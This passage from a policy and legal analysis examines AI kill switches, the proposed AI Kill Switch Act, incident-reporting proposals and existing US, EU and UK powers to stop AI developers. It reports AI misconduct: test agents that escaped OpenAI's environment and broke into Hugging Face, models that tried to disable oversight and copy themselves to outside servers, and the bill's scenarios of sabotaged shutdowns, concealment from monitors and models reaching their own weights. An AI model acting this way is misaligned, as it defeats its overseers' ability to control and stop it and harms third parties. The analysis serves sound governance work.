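The answer reverses if a stop would avert only 5 percent of the expected harm, perhaps because a rival would soon build the same system. The threshold then rises to 4 percent, so a 1.8 percent chance is no longer enough. Much of the public argument about kill switches is in effect about e, the share of the expected harm that a stop would avert. Hale (2026), in *'You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reports that the UK government rejected calls for a kill switch. The headline refers to the argument that superintelligences built in the United States would steamroll Britain anyway. Washington Examiner's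 *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) claims that a kill switch would bring about the disaster itself. If that is true, e is negative and no amount of evidence could justify a stop.

Before deciding on a long stop, officials can also order a short pause after the first warning while a separate team runs a second, equally accurate test. If its errors are independent of the first test's, the second test would clear about 94 percent of the paused developers. The chance of disaster from a cleared developer would be about 0.2 percent, below the original threshold, so it could resume. For those that failed again, the chance would be about 24 percent, high enough to justify a stop even if e were only 5 percent. Needless long stops would fall from 4,995 to about 250, although the second test would wrongly clear 9 of the 90 dangerous developers. If both teams used the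 same flawed method, the second result would add much less evidence.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule needs numbers that nobody has. Evaluators can estimate a test's false alarm rate by trying it on models that have so far been harmless, but they can't measure its hit rate without a record of disasters. A developer and a government would probably choose very different figures, and each could get the answer it wanted. The size of the harm is especially easy to inflate. If the disaster in the example would cost $5 trillion, the threshold would be 0.08 percent, below the 0.1 percent prior, and the rule would favour stopping every developer even without a warning sign.

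It is also unclear how to price harm to a country's elections or courts. Economists can estimate the cost of rebuilding a power grid, but people who lose the ability to remove their rulers lose more than money, and they may never regain that ability. The risk of such a loss supports requiring less evidence for a stop, but doesn't determine how much less.

The rule compares stopping with doing nothing, but officials usually have other choices. Suppose better filters would cost $100 million and avert 40 percent of the expected harm, while a full stop would cost $1.9 billion more and avert another 10 percent. The threshold for choosing the stop over the filters would then be 1.9 percent, slightly above the 1.8 percent chance after one warning.

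A needless stop harms the developer and its customers, while everyone benefits when a stop averts a disaster. Compensating companies that turn out to be harmless would make this fairer and might discourage frivolous orders.

Finally, frequent stops could make the warnings less reliable. A developer that expects to lose $2 billion whenever it reports an alarming test may run fewer tests or report the results more favorably. If the hit rate fell as a result, the government would be less well informed.

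### The AI Kill Switch Act

Legislators have mostly listed triggering events rather than probabilities. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The bill would let the secretary of homeland security stop AI systems, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency.

The bill covers AI systems trained with computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. It applies only to companies that operate such a system, or a product containing one, and offer it to others through a hosted or similar service. A company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* quotes a Reed Smith lawyer who calls this threshold very high and expects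 few companies to reach it.

Revenue is a poor measure of danger, though the revenue test makes sense if the aim is to spare small businesses. A well-funded start-up could train a powerful model before selling anything, and the bill would not cover it. The secretary could close this gap when updating the definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days and every year afterwards. The update must consider a model's capabilities, national security and how a developer distributes its weights. The exemption for purely personal, academic or non-commercial use would remain.

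Four kinds of event, which the bill calls covered incidents, could lead to an emergency order:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down, or interference with it;
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
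- a loss-of-control scenario, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill's examples of loss of control include a system that changes its safety restrictions without permission and one that gains access to its own weights. Only the clause about deaths and economic damage requires actual harm. The other clauses could apply to near misses, and the loss-of-control clause is broad enough to include quite trivial misbehaviour, such as a coding agent that takes a shortcut nobody wanted. The requirement that any order be proportionate would have to prevent officials from overreacting.

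The list was clearly written with disobedient AI in mind, so it fits some threats to the state better than others. If a developer's leaders used an obedient model to seize power, they would have intended its conduct, so the clauses on unintended harm and unintended goals would probably not apply. The list also omits a foreign government's theft of a model's weights and a ministry's dependence on one supplier.

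### What the secretary could order

Developers would have to be able to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts and shut a system down. When writing the rules, the secretary would also have to consider requiring a graduated set of tools:

- slowing a system down or limiting its users or computing power;
- disabling a particular capability;
- suspending the system;
- shutting it down;
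- moving work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version.

The backup is important because a sudden shutdown could cause harm, for example if a hospital or power company relied on the model. The bill tells the secretary to consider this risk. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that mandatory kill switches would endanger critical infrastructure. The Clipper chip was a 1990s encryption device whose keys the US government would have held, and security researchers feared that others would exploit the same access. Similarly, an attacker who took control of a kill switch could turn off a service many people needed.

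An emergency order under the bill could stop inference, cut off users or shut a system down. The bill does not list halting training among these powers, although its wording leaves some room to argue that a proportionate order could include it. The developer would have to preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The agency would then verify compliance, by inspecting the site if necessary, and the secretary would report to Congress. The bill sets no expiry date for an order.

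Defying an emergency order could cost a developer up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. The secretary would have to give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing either penalty. If a shutdown cost a developer $2 billion, as in the invented example, the maximum penalty would take 100 days to reach that amount. A wealthy company might therefore find it cheaper to pay, at least for a while. But the secretary could ask the attorney general to go to court, where a judge could order the company to comply.

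A developer would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force during this time. The developer could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. This process puts speed first, which is reasonable when a system is out of control. But a wrongly stopped developer could lose weeks of business before a judge looked at the evidence, and the bill doesn't provide for compensation.

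### An order only after an incident

Under the bill, the secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". Several descriptions suggest a wider power. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) refers to models that the government "deems too dangerous". In Congressman Ted Lieu's announcement, Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says the government could act when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophe.

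The bill mentions "credible risk" in the passage about the graduated tools that developers might have to maintain, but it doesn't let the secretary order their use on the same evidence. If a test showed that a model could disable the power grid, the secretary could require the developer to have a working off switch, but could not yet order anyone to use it.

The sponsors say the bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face attack and the June order against Anthropic's models. The bill probably would not have authorised the June order, which followed a jailbreak. A user can get round a model's filters without causing 10 deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control.

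The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The exclusion makes sense because testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and developers would have a strong motive to test less if each success could lead to a shutdown.

The drawback is that officials could not act on some of the best early evidence. In the same announcement, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from technology, supports the bill partly because advanced models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers "in controlled testing". Those attempts would not justify an order under the bill, so the secretary would have to wait until a system did something similar outside a test.

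### Agents that escape from a test

It is unclear how the exclusion would apply to the agents that left OpenAI's test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a government lawyer could argue that the test legally ended when the agents got out and that their attack on Hugging Face's servers was an ordinary incident.

OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define or limit to a controlled environment. The agents were still trying to pass OpenAI's test when they attacked Hugging Face. The sponsors clearly want the bill to cover a case like this, but they also say it is about deployed models that go rogue, and OpenAI wasn't offering these models to customers in that test.

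If the exclusion did not apply, the secretary would probably rely on the loss-of-control clause, because OpenAI had intended the agents to pass a hacking test but presumably not to attack a real company. Even then, the order would have come late, because developers would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, and OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until July 20. Its report would have been due on August 4, almost three weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. An order in late July could still have kept the models offline while investigators checked for other intrusions.

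Congress could settle the legal question by ending the exclusion as soon as a system reaches any computer outside the approved test environment. Developers could still provoke dangerous behaviour inside that environment without risking a stop order, and they would have a strong incentive to build it well.

### The national security case

Ortega, of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, proposes an earlier trigger. Before releasing a frontier model, its developer would write a "national security case", a safety case arguing that the model does not endanger national security. The case would divide this conclusion into smaller claims and support each with evidence. Any event that weakened one of these claims would count as an incident.

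For example, a developer might claim that its model can't help people who lack hacking expertise intercept and alter communications on critical infrastructure. It might support this with an experiment in which novices did no better with the model than without it. If the developer later found the model helping someone attempt such an attack on an electrical substation, it would have to report an incident, whether or not the attack succeeded.

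Under Ortega's proposal, developers would have 24 hours from discovering an incident to notify a government agency. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, such as restoring an electricity grid. It could also examine the model and the developer's documents to find the cause, and require all relevant developers to improve their security. Ortega does not set out a power to close a developer, so the proposal would mainly get evidence to officials early enough for them to decide on a stop.

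Other dangerous industries also count near misses. In 2024 a nuclear operator in Connecticut notified the Nuclear Regulatory Commission because a secondary containment building, which would limit the escape of radiation if the reactor core melted, had not worked for eight hours. There was no sign of an imminent meltdown. American laboratories must also report when a genetically engineered organism escapes its containment, even if nobody comes close to falling ill.

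Ortega's definition is meant to be easier to apply than one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which depends on whether an event "could plausibly lead" to serious harm. Staff handling an attack on a water plant may not know enough about water systems to judge that. They can more easily check whether the event contradicts something the company has already written down.

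But a developer could reduce the number of reportable incidents by making fewer claims. Ortega suggests that an agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Broad claims bring back some of the vagueness the proposal is meant to avoid, since people can disagree about what is unacceptable. Ortega also does not say how strong the evidence must be before an event "weakens" a claim. Under the threshold rule, any such event raises p, but perhaps only from 0.1 to 0.11 percent.

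This matters less for a reporting duty than for a stop order, because a needless report does little harm. A government could sensibly require reports of every weakened claim, investigate the worrying ones and stop a developer only when the investigation raises p above a much higher threshold.

As written, the proposal would have missed the Hugging Face attack too, because it covers only publicly released models. Ortega notes that developers could also write cases for models they use internally. A claim that test agents cannot reach the internet would have failed in May, when one of OpenAI's agents reached it. A duty to report this could have alerted officials about six weeks before the attack, if the people at OpenAI who noticed the activity had recognised what it meant.

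Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a November 2026 article for corporate risk managers, says that an updated federal bill called the FRONTIER Act would add civil penalties for near misses. If the penalty applies to the near miss itself, developers will have a reason not to report it. In American aviation, by contrast, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty.

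### California's recommendations

California has proposed a shutdown power that depends partly on whether the developer cooperates. In September 2026 the Governor's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked state officials to consult experts on stronger AI safety laws. The officials were to consider, among other things, whether frontier models should have a "kill switch" that independent organisations would test regularly, and whether reportable incidents should include loss of control.

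The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations on November 18. Under them, the state would set minimum safety standards, and independent organisations would test models during training, development and deployment. Developers would need verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

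Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong. The governor's announcement doesn't mention this condition. If the law includes it, developers would get the first chance to act, which suits them best when they understand the fault and can fix it quickly. But the condition would not cover a company that tries to contain a model and fails. The state should be able to act then too, for instance by ordering a data centre to cut the power.

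The recommendations would also shorten the normal deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the law already requires a report within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. The shorter deadline would therefore matter most for near misses and other events whose importance is not obvious at first.

Another recommendation would let the state intervene before an incident. Officials could limit the use of AI to design its own successors, and developers would have to disclose how much computing power they devote to automating AI development. A limit on computing power would be easier to check than a judgment about danger, but it would be crude, because one research team might use a large amount harmlessly while another made a dangerous breakthrough with much less.

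All of these triggers depend on honest testing. At a state senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR said auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies they examine, so that they can keep working with them. The panel suggested that officials might assign auditors to companies instead of letting the companies hire them. This could improve a test's hit rate without changing the test.

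The recommendations are not yet law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature on full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".

### Frazier's three questions

Klaassen and Frazier ask who would pull an AI off switch, what it would shut off and when. They wrote in October, after polls had found that six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity one day. Such fear can push legislators to create a power before deciding how to use it. Officials can also learn very little from it about whether a particular developer is dangerous.

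The AI Kill Switch Act is quite clear about who decides. It is less complete about what to shut off, since it lists the actions a secretary may order but also covers products that merely contain a frontier model. An order against the model could affect thousands of such products, most of them harmless. The bill is detailed about when to act, but a secretary would still have to judge what goal a developer intended and whether a system had concealed something or simply failed to record it.

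Other proposals leave more to judgment. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), released by the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs on November 19, outlines a bill called the SAFE AI Act. Bureau of AI writes that the bill would let the government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", but objects that neither this phrase nor California's "emergency" specifies what evidence officials need.

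According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), Anthropic has drafted a narrower rule that would let the government act against advanced models only in cases of imminent, catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Tech Times UK asks in its headline whether 50 people would have to be at risk first, and critics accuse Anthropic of trying to dictate an acceptable body count. They could say the same of any numerical threshold, including the 10 deaths in the AI Kill Switch Act. The imminence requirement is a greater problem. It protects developers from speculative orders, but a danger can be serious before it is imminent, and once a group of agents is about to attack, an order may come too late to prevent much of the harm.

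At the other extreme, Senate negotiators have considered letting the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If officials used this power before a model's release, they would have to rely mainly on its measured capability and the quality of the developer's safeguards. They would act early but make more mistakes.

A law could reduce this conflict by requiring stronger evidence for longer orders. A failed safeguard or a single alarming test might justify a pause of a few days while independent evaluators repeated the test. To extend the pause, officials would have to show a court that the evaluators had confirmed the danger or that the developer had obstructed them.

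## What legal powers governments hold

A duty to protect the state doesn't by itself give officials the legal authority to use whatever means they think necessary. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills because a strike was about to interrupt the supply of steel for weapons. Although supplying the army was plainly the government's job, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, 6 to 3, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave him the power to take the mills.

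No federal statute specifically covers stopping an AI developer. In *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*, Forrest (2026) found executive orders, a presidential memorandum and export directives, but no overarching federal regulations. Officials must therefore rely on powers that Congress granted for other purposes. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) surveyed these powers, including some far-fetched ones, and concluded that a full licensing system would need new legislation.

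### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends controlled goods, software or technology abroad. A company may also need a licence to release controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. Under the rules, such a release is a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

The Commerce Department normally publishes lists of controlled items, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which privately tells it that it needs a licence for a particular product or customer. The legal website Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters are fast because they require no public notice or hearing. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export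 bureau, told a House committee that the June letter to Anthropic had no interagency review and that none was required. Congress exempted export controls from most of the ordinary law on rulemaking and judicial review, so a company that sues usually has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the June letter. One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that pose an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the second ground some factual basis, but considers it unprecedented to restrict every foreign person worldwide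 on these grounds.

A government can use an export control order to delay a release or suspend access, although the order legally covers only foreigners. Americans also lost access to the models under the June order because Anthropic could not quickly separate its foreign users from the rest. A developer that checked its customers' nationality could keep serving Americans under a similar order. HSF Kramer, another law firm, notes that Anthropic has updated its privacy policy so that it can collect this information. Export controls don't forbid training, but they could slow it, because a developer might need licences for foreign engineers who work with the weights.

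### Why using a model may not be an export

A customer who uses a model over the internet sends questions and receives answers, but never sees the source code or the weights, which stay in the data centre. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat the exchange as a release of the model's technology.

The Commerce Department's earlier positions support this view. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In a 2016 rule, the department explained that potential access alone is not a release of a technology, because it does not reveal the technology.

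The government's best reply is that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this to its models. But the rules expressly exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to something like the source code. If the possibility of laborious extraction doesn't make object code controlled technology, it is hard to see why it should make a chatbot's answers controlled technology.

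Rozenshtein, who considers the government's legal authority plausible, has also suggested that an individual answer might be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item, such as a weapon component. This could justify blocking some answers, but the June letter restricted whole models and named no such items.

Congress has considered a bill that would settle the question by letting Commerce regulate remote access to controlled items. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The office of Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the Senate version, had acknowledged that the 2018 act "does not explicitly address remote access" (2025). The bill was still pending when Commerce sent its June letter. Mayer Brown infers that legislators believed the department lacked the power, though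 a court could also read the bill as an attempt to remove doubt.

Sending the weights abroad is a much easier case, because whoever receives them has the technology itself. The controls still have a gap, because the Trump administration abandoned a Biden-era rule that would have put advanced weights on the control list. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish technical thresholds for all developers in a holding category for newly controlled items. Developers would then know in advance what the government considers dangerous, but the thresholds would do little about weights that are already public. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can deal with public weights only at certain chokepoints.

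### Emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president restrict many kinds of transaction after declaring a national emergency. The emergency must stem from an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and the transactions must involve a foreign interest. The act applies more naturally to remote services than export law does, and the Treasury has already used it to restrict certain cloud services to Russia.

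The act would fit a case in which a hostile government was using an American model, but it would fit badly if an American developer were losing control of its own system, because that threat would come from inside the country. The act also exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. Officials cannot expect courts to read its general wording broadly either. The Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* in February 2026 that the act's power to regulate imports does not include tariffs. The act could therefore support suspending foreign access to a model, but hardly a general halt to a developer's work.

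Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closer to a power to shut AI down. According to Bullock and colleagues, it allows the president to shut down or seize certain electronic devices in a national emergency. If "devices" includes data-centre computers, the section could support a suspension, a halt to training or even a takeover. But Congress was thinking of radio in 1934, and Bullock and colleagues thought the government was unlikely to use the section against AI.

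### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, another product of the Korean War, is mainly a way to get things made. Under Title I, the president can make companies put defence contracts first and can allocate materials, services and facilities as national defence requires. Officials might try to halt a training run by allocating the developer's computers to other work, but that would be closer to directing the developer than to stopping it. The president must also find that a material is scarce and essential to defence before controlling its general distribution in the civilian market.

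In 2023 the Biden administration used Title VII of the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their training runs, security and test results. Critics objected that the act concerned production, not restriction. Bullock and colleagues found this dubious, since Title VII gives the president broad power to demand information. The objection would be much stronger against an order to stop work.

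Title VII also lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and protect the companies from antitrust claims. The president must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence. Developers could then agree to pause together without fear of breaking competition law, though the government could not use this power to make them agree. This could help with the problem behind the September lawsuit over the slowdown.

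The act's main powers lapse unless Congress renews them. The 2019 renewal ran until September 2025, so any later use depends on a further extension.

### Contracts, consumer protection and criminal law

A government can refuse to buy from a developer it considers dangerous. A supply-chain risk designation depends mainly on whether an adversary might sabotage or subvert a government system through the supplier's product. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the administration tried to use this power to make federal agencies permanently stop using Anthropic's products and to stop defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even outside military work. Anthropic has challenged the designation in court.

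Such a ban can seriously harm a company, but the company remains free to train models and sell them to everyone else. The ban gives the government no legal basis for any of the five kinds of stop. A narrower refusal to buy could still reduce the government's dependence on one supplier.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further than most agencies in making companies give up AI models. In a 2021 settlement, the photo-storage company Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. To use this power, the commission must show that a business practice is deceptive, or unfair because it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers. A threat to elections or the armed forces would be hard to describe in those terms.

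Criminal law punishes people and companies for what they have done, and sometimes for what they have planned. The main federal computer crime statute covers people who break into computers knowingly or intentionally. It would apply to a criminal who sent an AI agent into a hospital's network, but probably not to OpenAI's conduct in July, since the company apparently did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face.

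If a developer's leaders plotted to overthrow the government by force, prosecutors could charge them with seditious conspiracy, which carries up to 20 years in prison. The offence requires at least two people, so an executive who relied on AI systems instead of human accomplices might not be guilty of it, in which case prosecutors would have to charge another offence, such as insurrection. Investigators with a warrant could also seize computers, which might interrupt training for a while. To issue the warrant, a judge would need probable cause to believe that the computers contained evidence of a crime or that someone had used them to commit one, so evidence that a model was dangerous would not be enough.

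### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals mostly with defence against hacking. Agencies must strengthen their networks, and the Treasury must set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.

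The main provision for developers is a voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the government helps choose those partners. Because the tests measure only hacking ability, a model mainly useful for making biological weapons or manipulating voters might not be covered.

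Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any authority to create a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This gives developers limited protection, because the disclaimer applies only to the order's own section on frontier models and another clause leaves agencies' existing powers intact. Commerce therefore did not breach the order when it sent its export control letter to Anthropic ten days later. The order also creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court.

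Legal commentators differ on whether the order is a good start. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. A separate Just Security article calls the classified benchmark "a sturdy foundation" for reviewing frontier models, but argues that the administration weakened it by refusing to make the review binding. These views are compatible, since Congress could adopt the tests and add the missing obligations and safeguards.

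The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order provides no new money for the work and that the review would miss important models if their developers declined to take part. It adds that thirty days may be too short to identify the risks.

### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the two-page accord asks developers to set up:

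- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent auditor or evaluator that checks them from outside;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. It had no deadlines until December 3, when the administration's AI task force met the companies. They agreed that each company will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, and that minimum standards for those controls must be in place by January 31, 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

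The last commitment is weaker because the companies only "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Under the accord, the government could not penalize a company that missed every deadline, and an auditor who discovered a serious danger could not stop the model. The promises may still have some legal effect, because the Federal Trade Commission has treated broken privacy promises as deception and could try the same argument about safety.

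### Is the review a licence?

The administration reportedly finished the review framework required by Executive Order 14409 in early August but did not publish it. In September, advocates asked Trump to release it in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Some basic facts were still unknown in October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covered, who had access to it and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework excludes models with published weights, including some of the most capable Chinese models.

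In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Conner argues that under this arrangement the government now decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it, all without authorisation from Congress. He sees the use of export controls against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. HSF Kramer, taking a business perspective, similarly warns that the possibility of a sudden export order makes it risky not to take part.

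Conner is right about the pressure, but the arrangement lacks some important features of a licensing system. A licence applicant can read the rules, receives a decision and can usually appeal it, while a developer that "volunteers" to delay a release may have no decision to appeal. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic's Mythos model may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

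### Free speech

New legislation would also have to comply with the US Constitution. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine two possible laws. One would require developers to get government approval before releasing a model, and the other would let officials classify AI research as secret. Both raise the question of whether the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers software.

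The leading case began when Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption program called Snuffle and the State Department required a licence to export it. A federal district court held in 1996 that the program's source code was speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case and never issued a final ruling, so the opinion is not binding. The panel had also limited its reasoning to source code, which programmers read and use to exchange ideas.

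Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Weights are closer to object code, because they direct a machine and a human reader can learn almost nothing from them. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers their status unclear but still recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections.

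*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, shows what such protections might require. The Supreme Court held that the censor must decide quickly, go to court to justify a ban and bear the burden of proof. Mark and Scher think a system for approving model releases would probably survive if it had safeguards like these. The AI Kill Switch Act instead leaves the developer to petition a court after the order takes effect. That could be a weakness if judges decided that operating a model was a form of speech, though they may well see it as conduct.

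Classifying research would be much harder to defend. A ban on publication is a classic prior restraint, which courts presume is unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. According to Mark and Scher, the government would have to show that a paper on AI posed a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. Few papers would meet that test, because a new training method usually becomes dangerous only after someone spends a lot of money applying it.

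The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret even if a private person works it out. In 1979 a federal judge relied on the act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after others published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the ban was constitutional.

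Informal pressure can also violate the First Amendment. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island state commission with no power to ban books advised distributors which ones were objectionable, and police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done in response. The Supreme Court treated this as censorship. A developer could make a similar argument about a request to delay a model's release, but it would have to prove that officials threatened it and persuade the court that the release was speech. It would also have to be willing to sue the government.

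### Due process and presidential power

The Constitution forbids the federal government to take property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a hearing beforehand, except in emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a mine immediately if it endangered the public, partly because the owner could get a prompt review afterwards. A similar law for AI developers would probably be constitutional. Mark and Scher think a system of approvals would carry negligible due process risk, but advise legislators to state clearly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

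The larger obstacle is the limit on presidential power that Truman met in the steel case. Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in that case is still the usual guide to presidential power. The president's authority is greatest when Congress has approved an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent and weakest when Congress has opposed it. In 1947 Congress had considered letting the president seize factories during labour disputes and decided against it. A president who took over an AI developer without a statute would be in a similar position, even with a better reason than Truman had.

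Courts have also become less willing to let agencies read new powers into old statutes. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic and political importance. Mark and Scher expect this doctrine to apply to a system for approving AI models, so Congress would have to create it. They also worry that agencies write rules too slowly to keep up with the technology. Congress could reduce the delay by setting the main standard itself and letting officials update the technical thresholds, as it already does in several other industries.

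### The European Union

The European Commission has a more direct power to remove a model from the market. Article 93 of the AI Act allows it to request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. This power applies from August 2, 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act's duties.

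The process can start with an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission can then demand documents and evaluate the model, with access to its source code if necessary. If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission may ask for measures to reduce the danger. Under the text, a request for withdrawal need only be "necessary and appropriate", though European courts would also expect it to be proportionate. The definition of systemic risk covers serious effects on public security or society as a whole, which could include several threats to national institutions.

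A provider that ignores a request under Article 93 can face a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

The power applies only to the European market, so an American developer could withdraw a model from Europe and continue to sell it elsewhere. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it gives the Commission no clear authority to halt a training run. It also leaves national security to the member states. If AI agents attacked a government during a developer's internal tests, national authorities would probably have to rely on their own criminal and emergency laws.

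### The United Kingdom and China

Britain has no similar power to withdraw a model. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with their developers and cannot order them to stop. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can block the purchase of an AI company or attach conditions to it, but they cannot intervene simply because a company's technology is dangerous.

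Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives British ministers much wider powers in an emergency. They can make temporary regulations that prohibit activities or requisition property if they are satisfied that an emergency is occurring or about to occur, that the need is urgent and that existing law may not be enough. The emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or involve war or terrorism that threatens national security. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. Such regulations could impose almost any kind of stop on a developer in Britain, but most leading developers train their models abroad.

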